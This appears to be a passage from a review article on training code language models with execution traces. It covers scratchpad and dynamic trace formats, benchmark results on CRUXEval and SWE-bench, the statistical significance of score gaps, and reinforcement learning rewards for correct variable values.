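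The MBPP test also provides little evidence about iterators. The tracer had a fault that affected nested `for` loops, so the researchers rewrote them as `while` loops, where the counter is an ordinary variable. In a variant of the compact scratchpad that also traced the helper functions, the model got 80.6% right, or three more functions.

### Do the errors compound?

They also scored individual states on CRUXEval, counting a state as correct only if the next line, the variables and any iterators or stack values were all correct.

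| Format | Next line | Variables | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scratchpad | 91.9% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| Dynamic, one line | 99.5% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Dynamic, one instruction | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% |

For the dynamic line version, the formula p^T closely predicts the measured accuracy. With 96.3% accuracy per step and 8.3 steps, it gives 0.963^8.3 ≈ 0.73, and the measured value was 73.3%.

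The same calculation fails for the full scratchpad. It gives 0.864^10.8 ≈ 0.21, but the model got 78.7% of the outputs right, probably because its wrong states cluster in a minority of the traces. If a model makes one mistake at the fifth of ten states and carries the wrong value forward, six states are wrong. The figures fit this explanation. The scratchpad model got 75.5% of the traces entirely right. If the traces were of similar length, an average of 86.4% would mean that the others had about 44% of their states right, which is roughly what happens if they go wrong near the middle.

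This assumes that the scratchpad model's score comes from traces it wrote itself. In that case, its 86.4% can't be compared directly with the dynamic model's 96.3%, because the dynamic model started each step from a correct state. The scratchpad model does better on final outputs despite its lower score per state.

Even for the dynamic model, the close match on CRUXEval may be partly luck. The formula predicts 63% for the bytecode version, which scored 73.5%. On the nested loops, it predicts about 6% (0.963^73.8), but the measured score was 73.1%. The steps there must be far easier than the average CRUXEval step, which makes sense because `i = i + 1` is easier than finding a character in a string. The error rate depends heavily on what the steps do, so a rate measured on one kind of program can't predict how far a model will get on another.

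### Long runs

The program runs in CRUXEval are too short to show the advantage of dropping the history, so Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added three functions that can run for as long as the input requires: the Collatz function, a four-bit binary counter and a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers. They renamed each function `f` to make it harder to recognise. They tested Collatz and the counter on nine inputs each, from 4 to 3038, and Fibonacci on only the five smallest of these, up to 103.

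| Format | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic, one line | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic, skipping lines | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

The dynamic model's longest success was on the counter with an input of 3038, which took 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Its longest Collatz run was 619 steps, also with an input of 3038. The compact scratchpad reached at most 353 steps on Collatz and 479 on the counter.

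Those limits may have more to do with context length than with losing track of variables. The models could handle 8,192 tokens. By the estimates above, the full scratchpad needs about 8,500 tokens for Collatz starting from 103, the first input it got wrong. The compact version first failed on the next input, 457, which needs about 8,300. Neither format could have fit a 14,055-step trace. So the experiment shows that the dynamic form gets around a length limit, but it's weaker evidence that old states confuse a model. A fairer test would give all the formats enough room.

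*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that scratchpads become hard to use reliably over long sequences, and that nothing in a scratchpad checks whether each state follows from the previous one. Dynamic scratchpads have the same weakness, since a wrong state goes straight into the next prompt.

The 14,055-step run is less varied than its length suggests. The counter has four bits, which return to their starting values every 16 passes, so after that only the loop's position is new in the state. The model still had to complete thousands of steps without an error, but it was repeating a small set of updates. Collatz is a harder test in this respect because the values of n keep changing.

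The dynamic model failed only once on the counter, at 2620. Its successful run for 3038 goes through all the same bit patterns and loop positions as the run for 2620, and then continues. Only `n`, the number of passes to make, is different. So the length of the run didn't cause the failure. The model may have stopped the loop at the wrong point, or made a slip that depended on the number 2620 in the prompt. Its only Collatz failure was also at 2620.

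With so few inputs, the difference between five and eight correct answers is only three runs. The functions are also well-known exercises, and renaming them doesn't remove similar code from the training data. The results show that a small model can carry a state through thousands of steps in at least one simple loop, but they don't give a success rate for long loops in general.

### Skipping steps

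In the Collatz loop, a model that jumps ahead four lines moves from the start of one pass to the start of the next, for example from (n = 6, steps = 0) to (n = 3, steps = 1).

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues decided how far to jump by comparing the model's confidence in its possible predictions, measured by negative log-likelihood (lower means more confident). The model was often more confident in a longer jump than in the smallest one. On CRUXEval-O, it needed only about a third as many steps as the line-by-line version, but its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.8%. Computation also falls by less than the number of steps, because the model has to work out several predictions to choose one.

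Accuracy fell gradually as the jumps got longer. Confidence fell with it, so low confidence gave some indication that a prediction was likely to be wrong. The model could still predict the next line and the iteration count fairly well several steps ahead. Variables and return values were harder, presumably because they depend on every update in between.

Confidence was a good guide on Collatz, where the skipping model got eight of nine inputs right with 39% of the steps. On the counter it got only one right. The researchers then searched for the shortest chain of correct jumps, using Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and the true states to reject wrong predictions. This search solved all nine inputs, and took 1,520 steps instead of 14,055 for the longest. So the model could make correct jumps all the way through, but its confidence often pointed to a wrong one. (The search needs the correct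 trace in advance, so it isn't a method anyone could use in practice.)

### Formal traces or ordinary reasoning

CWM can predict an output either by writing a trace or by reasoning in ordinary language. *CWM* compares the two on CRUXEval-O, before and after reinforcement learning:

| What the model writes | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Only the return step of a trace | 59.1% | 58.1% |
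| A full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

After RL, the model predicts about 88% of the outputs correctly when it writes the full trace, using an average of 497 tokens. When it reasons in language, it predicts 94% correctly but uses 1,164 tokens. Some of the improvement may come from the extra length, which gives the model room to check its work.

Training probably explains more of the gap. Before RL, traces scored 4 points higher than reasoning in language. During RL, CWM was trained to reason in language, and its score in that mode rose by 11 points while its trace score hardly changed. The slightly different generation settings in the two columns are unlikely to explain such an uneven change. The result doesn't show how well traces would do with the same amount of training.

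The trace format also has a weakness that language doesn't. One CRUXEval function gets the string `hosu` and the letter `o`, and starts with this line:

```
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

The letter is at position 1, the length is 4, and 4 // 3 is 1, so `i` is max(1 − 1, 0), or 0. In trace mode, CWM had to write the value of `i` in one step and wrote 1. It traced the rest of the function correctly from that value, so it returned `osu` instead of `hosu`. When it reasoned in language, it worked out each part of the line separately and got the right answer. This fits Rahmani's finding that splitting complicated lines fixed some of CWM's errors. A bytecode trace would also have recorded each part, because each would have appeared on the stack.

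Another example goes the other way:

```
def f(nums):
    a = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        nums.insert(i, nums[a])
        a += 1
    return nums
```

For [1, 3, −1, 1, −2, 6], each of the six passes inserts another 1 at the front. CWM traced this correctly. When reasoning in language, it wrote the correct list after three passes, [1, 1, 1, 1, 3, −1, 1, −2, 6], but then read `nums[3]` as 3 instead of 1. It went through the loop again to check and made the same mistake. Meta picked both examples to illustrate a point, so they don't show how common either kind of error is.

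In trace mode, CWM predicted 96.9% of individual states exactly on CRUXEval. A state and its action together take about 23 tokens, so an average trace has around 20 steps. If errors were independent across steps, only about half the outputs would be right (p^T). As with the full scratchpad, the actual score is much higher, which again suggests that the errors cluster in a few traces.

### Jumping to a chosen line

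Programmers who debug a loop rarely look at every pass. They set a breakpoint, which stops the program at a chosen line, and look at the variables there. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) extends CWM's format to work the same way. Each action in the trace is now a debugger command, and the model predicts the resulting state.

The commands include stepping into a function, stepping over it, running to the function's return and running to a breakpoint. In the Collatz function, a breakpoint on line 8 takes the model to the next time that line runs, after `n` has been updated. A breakpoint on line 9 skips the whole loop and takes the model to `return steps`, where `steps` is 8 if the function started from 6. If the program never reaches the chosen line, the model should predict whether the program finishes normally, stops with an error or runs forever.

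A version with 32 billion parameters predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands, and scored 83.2% on CRUXEval-O. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens, scored 57.7%. Beck and colleagues also trained the models to run programs backwards, suggesting earlier states or inputs that could have led to a given state. As in input prediction, several answers may be right.

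Long jumps may still be hard for these models. Rahmani argues that showing the full state after every line turns a long tracking problem into a series of small updates, and that showing the state less often would make the problem hard for transformers again. For example, if the Collatz function starts from 3038, a model that jumps to line 9 has to predict the result of 154 passes through the loop without any of the values in between.

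## What does adding traces to pre-training or fine-tuning change?

Training on traces makes models much better at predicting what programs do, but there is little evidence that it helps them write better programs. In Meta's test, adding Python traces raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on CRUXEval-O from 44.6% to 73.9%, while the share of real software issues it could fix went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Other experiments found changes of a few points in either direction on code-writing tests, most of them too small to distinguish from chance.

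### Why it might help, and why it might not

*CWM* bases its argument for transfer on the skills of software engineers, who can tell how a line will change the local variables and how a change to one part of a codebase will affect the program's output. A model with the same skills might detect, while writing a loop, that it stops one pass too early. Meta expected these skills to help with writing, testing and debugging code, and to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

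In CWM's trace format, every action is a line of source code, so a model could predict the trace of a function that doesn't exist yet from a description and a few assertions, then collect the lines into a function. Meta shows a few early examples of CWM doing this. In the Collatz function, a trace for n = 6 contains every line of the body except `else`. But a trace for n = 8 never reaches the tripling line, because 8, 4 and 2 are all even, so a function assembled from that trace would only work for powers of 2.

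The main objection is that learning to predict traces may not teach a model to write code. A program and its input determine a single trace, but many programs may fit the examples in a coding request. For instance, the Collatz function and a function that counts halvings both return 3 for n = 8. Choosing between them requires an understanding of the request, and often knowledge of algorithms and libraries, which a list of variable values doesn't provide.

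A coding agent that can run its program gets the real variable values from the interpreter, so it may have less use for predicted ones.

Input prediction lies between the two tasks because the model is given the program but has to reason backwards from its output. If learning to run programs forwards gives a model a more general understanding of code, CRUXEval-I scores should rise along with CRUXEval-O scores.

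### Early positive reports

Several papers from 2023 to 2025 reported that execution data helped with coding tasks, but they compared quite different things.

Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer called CodeExecutor, starting from the code model UniXcoder. The training began with 9 million single-line programs and ended with 2.8 million altered contest submissions. On contest problems it hadn't trained on, CodeExecutor predicted the printed output correctly for 48% of programs and the whole trace for 33%.

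They also reported that the share of HumanEval's 164 code generation problems solved in one attempt rose from 12.5% to 17.9%. However, the code came from Codex, an OpenAI model they didn't train. Codex wrote 200 solutions to each problem, and CodeExecutor predicted what each would output on the examples in the problem description. They then kept the 50 solutions whose predicted outputs were closest to the expected ones. So the gain came from choosing among finished programs, and an interpreter could have produced their outputs without errors.

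*TRACED* (Ding, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) used traces to pre-train an encoder, a model that reads and classifies code but doesn't write it. The encoder learned to fill in hidden tokens, and to predict which lines run and the type and approximate size of each variable's value. Values fell into 30 categories, with every whole number from 1 to 10,000 counted as "positive regular". If a line ran more than once, *TRACED* kept only the values from the line's last run.

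These labels leave out most of what happens in a loop. In the Collatz run from 27, n stays below 10,000, so it would be labeled "positive regular" throughout, and the labels would reflect only the last value at each line. A model can use such labels to learn which branch a program takes, but not how to track a variable from one pass to the next.

The encoder was 12.4% better at predicting complete execution paths and 25.2% better at predicting variable values, in relative terms, than models pre-trained only on source code. It was also better at finding programs that do the same thing and at detecting vulnerabilities. This is evidence that what a model learns from execution can transfer to other tasks, but those tasks involve judging existing code rather than writing new code.

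Three later methods used execution data in other ways. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues and Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, describe them as follows:

- NExT (Ni and colleagues, 2024) adds real traces to the model's prompt and trains it to reason from them when repairing a program. The model doesn't have to predict the states, and each loop shows only its first two passes and its last.
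- SemCoder (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adds explanations of how code runs, written in ordinary language, to a model's training on coding instructions. It covers single Python functions.
- CODEI/O (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict inputs and outputs, with their reasoning in words. It doesn't record intermediate states, so any improvement from it can't be credited to traces.

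A more direct test is an ablation, in which researchers train the same model with and without traces and then compare how well the two versions write code. The earliest results of this kind were mixed. Training on outputs slightly improved Austin and colleagues' largest model, while Nye and colleagues' best trace-trained model solved fewer programming problems than the original.

### How large does a difference have to be?

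A benchmark score depends partly on which problems happen to be in the benchmark and partly on randomness in the model's answers. If a model solves a share p of N problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a score of 57% on HumanEval, this gives √(0.57 × 0.43 / 164), or 3.9 points. For a score of 18% on SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix 500 real issues in Python repositories, it gives 1.7 points.

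If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either score alone, or 5.5 points for HumanEval. The difference has to be almost 11 points, about 1.96 standard errors, to reach the usual 5% significance level.

Paired comparisons reduce this uncertainty because both models answer the same problems, and some problems are hard for both. Only the problems on which the models disagree affect the gap. Suppose that, out of N problems, one model alone solves b and the other alone solves c. The gap is (b − c) / N, and its standard error is about √(b + c) / N if neither model is better. If b is 13 and c is 10, the gap on HumanEval is 1.8 points and its standard error is 2.9 points. If b is 5 and c is 2, the gap is the same but the standard error is 1.6 points.

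*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra test questions. But it does need the results for each question, which papers often leave out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which draws on more than 100,000 pairs of models, offers a rule of thumb for such cases: the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. The table applies this rule to the benchmarks in the following experiments.

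| Benchmark | Problems | Score | Standard error | Gap needed, unpaired | Gap needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 57% | 3.9 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| MBPP | 500 | 52% | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 18% | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| CRUXEval | 800 | 45% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

Averaging many attempts at each problem reduces the detectable gap further. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together can bring it down to between 2 and 4 points on HumanEval. None of these figures includes the randomness of training, and two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can also differ by a point or two.

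### Meta's ablation

Meta's trace data covers more than single functions. For the contest programs, a Llama model wrote 262,000 solutions, balanced between correct and incorrect ones. Meta then dropped traces with more than 10,000 events or over 1 MB of data, leaving 70,000 traces from 33,000 programs. This filter would have removed a run as long as the 14,055-step binary counter. Meta also built over 35,000 repository images that can run their own tests, and traced tests from about 70,000 commits. Another model rewrote 75 million function traces as plain-language explanations.

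To find out what this data contributes, Meta trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. All of them had the same 6 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 1 trillion tokens of mid-training on one of four data mixes. The first mix had none of this data. The second added pull requests, which are proposed code changes from GitHub. The third added Python traces as well, and the fourth also added recordings of software agents at work.

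| Added data | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | Loss on correct patches | Loss on agent sessions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent recordings | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

The two loss columns show how well the model predicts text related to SWE-bench Verified, and lower is better. Meta measured the losses and the CRUXEval scores right after mid-training. It measured the SWE-bench Verified scores after SFT, without reinforcement learning.

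Adding traces raised the CRUXEval-O score by 29.3 points, far more than sampling error could explain. The CRUXEval-I score rose by 5.7 points, about three standard errors, so some of what the model learned from tracing programs forwards seems to have helped it reason backwards from outputs to inputs. But the SWE-bench Verified score fell by 0.2 points, or one issue out of 500, and the losses on patches and agent sessions barely changed.

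Traces may still affect how well models fix software. By Wang's rule of thumb, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −3.6 to +3.2 points. A real gain of 3 points would fit the data, and the agent recordings gained only slightly more, at 3.7 points. The evidence for the recordings is stronger partly because the loss on agent sessions also fell sharply, from 0.38 to 0.29, while traces produced no second sign of improvement.

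The agent recordings also resemble the test much more closely. They consist of 3 million sessions in which an agent edits files, runs commands and tries to fix a bug or implement missing code, with SWE-bench's repositories left out. The model learns to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's responses. Predicting the responses fits the idea of a code world model, but predicting the actions is direct practice in fixing software, and the ablation doesn't separate their effects.

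Meta also didn't test a mix with agent recordings but no traces. Traces might have contributed to the 22.1% by making the recordings more useful. Meta had expected the data to provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but it didn't repeat the comparison after that stage. The ablation has no HumanEval or MBPP scores, so it doesn't show whether traces help with short functions.

In this experiment, adding the agent recordings raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, but adding the traces didn't. Summaries can easily overstate the traces' effect. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, reports that execution traces and Docker environments, the isolated containers in which Meta's agents worked, can directly improve performance on downstream tasks, which is true of the two together. *CWM* itself cites Armengol-Estapé and colleagues as evidence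 that tracing improves code generation, although their paper found no conclusive improvement.

The scores of the full 32-billion-parameter CWM also don't show whether training on traces helped. It solved 68.6% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, against 65.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 70.0% for Mistral's Magistral Small, but the three models were trained differently in nearly every way. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B, which was trained without Meta's traces, did as well as CWM even at predicting whether a program would ever stop. Both got about 94% right on Meta's test of 230 short programs, half of which run forever.

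### Traces in a fine-tuning mix

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested short functions directly. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of coding examples, then repeated the training with 5% or 10% of the mix replaced by execution data. The models didn't write out traces during the tests, so any benefit had to come from what they had learned in training. The tests also included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to check for effects on general reasoning.

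| Training mix | HumanEval | MBPP | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding examples only | 56.7% | 52.2% | 36.4% | 42.9% | 66.3% |
| + input prediction, 10% | 51.8% | 52.3% | 34.8% | 43.8% | 66.0% |
| + output prediction, 10% | 56.7% | 23.8% | 41.8% | 41.1% | 65.1% |
| + compact traces, 10% | 58.5% | 53.0% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 67.5% |
| + compact traces, 5% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 38.0% | 42.9% | 66.3% |
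| + single steps, 10% | 53.7% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 65.0% |
| + steps of varying length, 10% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 66.2% |

The best mix for writing code had 10% compact traces and raised HumanEval by 1.8 points and MBPP by 0.8. On HumanEval, this meant solving 96 problems instead of 93. Even if the model trained on traces solved every problem the other model did plus three more, a difference this one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Training on single steps lowered the HumanEval score by five problems, which isn't significant either.

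After training on output prediction, the model scored 23.8% on MBPP, a drop much too large to be chance. But with 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 79.1%, compared with 80.7% without the extra data. It could evidently still write the programs, so the drop may have more to do with the form of its answers than with its ability.

Training on forward execution lowered CRUXEval-I in every case except the mix with 5% compact traces, where it stayed at 42.9%. Training on input prediction also lowered CRUXEval-O, from 36.4% to 34.8%. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues took this as a sign that the two directions have less in common than expected. Most of the drops are within the margin of error, and the largest, 3.5 points, is at the edge of it. But the results show no sign of the improvement in input prediction that Meta found.

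The scale of the training may explain part of this disagreement. Meta had traces from about 400 times as many functions as Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, whose mixes with traces raised CRUXEval-O by at most 2.4 points, compared with 29.3 for Meta. A model that has learned little about execution has little to transfer. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that traces may be more useful for tasks that depend on the program's state, such as writing tests or working with a debugger.

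### Traces as explanations for bug fixes

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, compared five trace formats on three base models: DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Unlike Meta, they used training examples that each contained a buggy program, a correct version and a trace that served as a rationale for the fix, so the study doesn't test training a model to predict the next state. They then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, including writing code from descriptions.

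The paper concludes that traces offer little benefit, noting that models without them had the best score in seven of nine code-writing comparisons. However, the fair comparison is with the model trained on the same repairs without the traces, and it had none of those seven best scores. Five went to the original models, before any of this fine-tuning, and two to models trained without the repair data.

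To keep the comparison fair, the next table averages over all five formats, since picking the best of the five afterwards would favour traces. BigCodeBench tests programs that call many libraries, and the LiveCodeBench results cover only its easy problems.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Repairs without traces | Repairs with traces, average | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | 71.9% | 75.9% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
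| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 41.5% | 45.4% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 40.8% | 35.7% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| Llama, MBPP | 58.6% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama, BigCodeBench | 31.4% | 31.6% | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama, LiveCodeBench | 27.3% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemma, MBPP | 63.7% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemma, BigCodeBench | 29.8% | 25.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma, LiveCodeBench | 32.8% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 13.0% |

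On average, traces add about 1 point. They help Gemma on all three tests, make little difference to Llama except on LiveCodeBench, and on balance hurt DeepSeek-Coder. The matched comparison is therefore somewhat more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion, but no trace format helps consistently.

The fine-tuning itself had much larger effects than the traces did. It cut Gemma's LiveCodeBench score from 32.8% to 6.7%, and adding traces recovered only a small part of that loss. Llama scored 73.7% on MBPP after training without repair data and 59.1% after training with it. With effects this large, a difference of a point or two could easily come from another detail of the training. For instance, the repair data had 19.6 to 33.4 million tokens with traces, but only 12.5 million without them.

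The traces also taught the models little about execution, changing their CRUXEval-O scores by about 0.1 points on average across the five formats and three models. The second stage of training had probably already produced most of the possible gain, since DeepSeek-Coder went from 40.4% to 55.4% with no repair data or traces. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether skill at predicting execution transfers to writing code, because the traces added almost none of that skill.

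Fixing bugs is closer to what the models had practised, but the gains there were small too. One version of the SemCoder format, which describes the program's run in words, raised the repair score for all three models by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues also gave models real traces during problem solving, to help them revise their solutions or choose between them. In 36 of 56 comparisons, this did no better than leaving the traces out.

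### Traces in fourteen languages

Gupta and colleagues at IBM ran a similar ablation during pre-training. Their trace dataset, CodeTrace, covers 14 programming languages and more than 5,000 libraries. A language model rewrites each source file, adding 15 to 25 commands that report events such as a branch, a pass through a loop or a change in a variable, and writes test inputs. The researchers run each program three times in a sandbox and discard it if the reports are empty or differ between runs. About three quarters of the files fail this check, leaving 1.3 million programs and 7.4 billion tokens. These traces cover far more kinds of software than traces of Python functions do, but they report selected events instead of the full state after every line.

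Gupta and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens and continued its training for another 100 billion. They trained one version on data that included CodeTrace along with several other kinds of synthetic code data, and another on data that left it out.

| Test | Without CodeTrace | With CodeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| MBPP | 31.0% | 38.6% |
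| CRUXEval-O | 38.5% | 40.8% |
| CRUXEval-I | 37.8% | 37.7% |
| C++ problems | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| JavaScript problems | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Go problems | 17.8% | 53.6% |
| Java problems | 21.6% | 32.6% |
| DevEval | 4.67% | 6.50% |
| TraceEval | 0.75% | 12.10% |

In TraceEval, models predict traces in CodeTrace's format and are scored on how much of their text overlaps with the correct trace. Some of the improvement on TraceEval must therefore come from learning the format. On CRUXEval, which has a different format, output prediction rose by only 2.3 points and input prediction didn't change.

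The results for writing code are mixed. The HumanEval score fell by four problems, which is within the margin of error. The MBPP score rose by 7.6 points, which is outside the margin of error, but MBPP scores in this study depend heavily on how models name functions. Some MBPP tests call functions with unusual names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. A model trained mostly on tidied-up code tends to write `is_power_of_two` instead, and fails the test even if its program is otherwise right. One such model scored only 5.6%. CodeTrace may have raised the MBPP score by making the training data more varied in style.

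Adding CodeTrace raised the Go score from 17.8% to 53.6%, but the same base model scored 74.7% after training on ordinary code alone. Some of the other data had evidently lowered the Go score, and CodeTrace recovered part of the loss. The Java scores are even less reliable, because the paper lists another model twice with identical Python, C++ and JavaScript scores but gives its Java score as 23.0% in one place and 0.0% in the other.

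Traces can't replace ordinary code data, either. After training on 10 billion tokens of CodeTrace alone, the model scored 18.9% on HumanEval and 0.8% on MBPP, although its TraceEval score of 13.55% was higher than the 12.10% in the table. Later in the paper, the model trained on the full mix scored 83.5% on HumanEval after fine-tuning, compared with 76.8% for the model trained on ordinary code. That result doesn't isolate the effect of CodeTrace, because the full mix also contained the other synthetic data.

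The most promising sign of transfer is on DevEval, which has 1,488 tasks in which a developer asks for help with an existing source file, such as debugging it, adding a feature or translating it into another language. A language model compares each answer with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the score is the share of comparisons won. Adding CodeTrace raised this from 4.67% to 6.50%, a gain of nearly three standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. Both these tasks and trace prediction require the model to work out what an existing program does, so a benefit is more plausible here than in writing a function from scratch. But the gain is under 2 points, and it comes from a single training run for each mix, with another model judging the answers.

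## What does rewarding correct variable values in reinforcement learning change?

Rewarding models for each correct variable value makes them better at following programs, mostly on the kinds of questions the reward covers. In three papers from 2025 and 2026, each paper's main model also wrote slightly better code, scoring 1.4 to 2.8 points above the fairest available baseline. But when two other teams repeated one of these methods, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on one model and worse on three. Only one of the three methods rewards values in the middle of a loop.

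### What a failed test leaves out

Suppose a model writes the Collatz function correctly, except that it starts with `steps = 1` instead of `steps = 0`. For n = 6, the function returns 9 instead of 8 and fails its test. A pass-or-fail reward gives this program 0, the same as a program that does nothing useful.

Most of the work described here uses an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward R. Its advantage A compares that reward with the rest of the group:

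A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in an attempt normally gets the same advantage, so in the Collatz example, training would make the correct halving line less likely along with the wrong `steps = 1`. Some of this noise averages out over many attempts, since the halving line also appears in programs that pass. But Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) argue in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* that this noise is the main obstacle once a model reliably writes programs that run.

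Partial credit can soften the all-or-nothing reward. *RLPF* (2026) gives −0.05 if there is no usable program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. This helps early in training, when most attempts fail. It wouldn't help much with the faulty Collatz function, though, because every program that runs but gives a wrong answer gets the same 0.10.

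Kumar and colleagues use traces to find the mistake in a failed program. They run the program and a correct solution on the same input, and a second language model looks for the first point where the states differ. Only the code responsible for that difference gets the negative advantage. For the faulty Collatz function, that would be the line `steps = 1`. With this method, their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% with ordinary GRPO. Both gains are within sampling error, and the HumanEval gain amounts to five problems. The method also needs a correct solution that works in a similar way to the failed program, because two correct programs can have very different traces.

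When training rewards variable values, the model gets a finished program and an input, predicts some of the values, and earns credit for each correct one. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a program with four variables and never gets all four right. An all-or-nothing reward would score every attempt zero, but with credit for each value the scores might range from 0 to 3/4, so GRPO can still reinforce the better attempts.

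Rewarding each variable value separately gives the model more information than rewarding the average. Four values can be right or wrong in 16 combinations, but their average has only five possible levels. A model that scores 3/4 isn't told directly which value was wrong.

Either way, the reward is for reading programs, so any improvement in writing them is transfer.

### Turning failed programs into exercises

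Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, train both skills at once. Their model tries to solve programming problems and gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test. When a program runs but gives a wrong answer, the method turns it into an exercise: given this program and this input, what is the last value of each variable? The reward is the share of values that the model gets right:

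R = (1/|V|) · Σ 1[v̂_k = v_k]

Here V is the set of variables, v̂_k is the model's prediction for variable k, v_k is the true value, and 1[...] is 1 if v̂_k equals v_k and 0 otherwise. For the faulty Collatz function with n = 6, the right answer is n = 1 and steps = 9. A model that answers n = 1 and steps = 8 scores 1/2.

Training starts with only programming problems, then adds exercises as failed programs accumulate, until the exercises make up 40% of each batch. Collecting the true values takes almost no extra computation, because training already runs every program to test it.

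Jiang and colleagues justify the exercises by arguing that ordinary RL teaches a model little about execution. In a test where the model had to get the return value and every variable's final value right, ordinary RL improved on the base model by only 4%. In their example of a program with a loop, neither model could follow the variables from one pass to the next. RL can teach more than this, though, since it made CWM much better at predicting outputs by reasoning in language.

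These are the results for the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct:

| Test | Base model | GRPO | CodeRL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| LeetCode | 50.6% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, writing code | 34.3% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| MBPP | 70.7% | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| LiveBench | 46.4% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, output prediction | 60.8% | 66.0% | 85.0% |

The headline average gain of 4.6% is relative and covers only the first three tests, where the average score rose from 60.9 to 63.7, or 2.8 points. The HumanEval gain is only six problems, but scores rose on all five tests of writing code, which is better evidence than a gain on any one of them. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so CodeRL+ had fewer attempts at writing code. However, all five scores come from a single training run of each version, so the same good or bad luck could have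 affected all of them.

Even this model improved only slightly at writing code, while its output prediction improved by 19 points over GRPO.

The gap was much bigger on Llama 3.1 8B, where CodeRL+ averaged 42.1% on the three main tests and GRPO averaged 30.9%. But CodeRL+ scored 40.9% on output prediction, almost the same as the untrained model's 40.7%. If better variable tracking had caused the improvement in writing code, output prediction should have clearly improved too. Some of the gap may come from the exercises making training more stable, since GRPO had lowered Llama's HumanEval score from 68.9% to 59.8%.

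The same explanation could apply to the results with two other RL algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++. Adding the exercises raised the model's average score by about 7 points with each algorithm, but without the exercises, both algorithms left the model worse than before training.

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that a reward based on static checks, which examine the code without running it, improved three of four models. This is another reason for caution, because a second reward can evidently help a model write code without teaching it anything about variable values.

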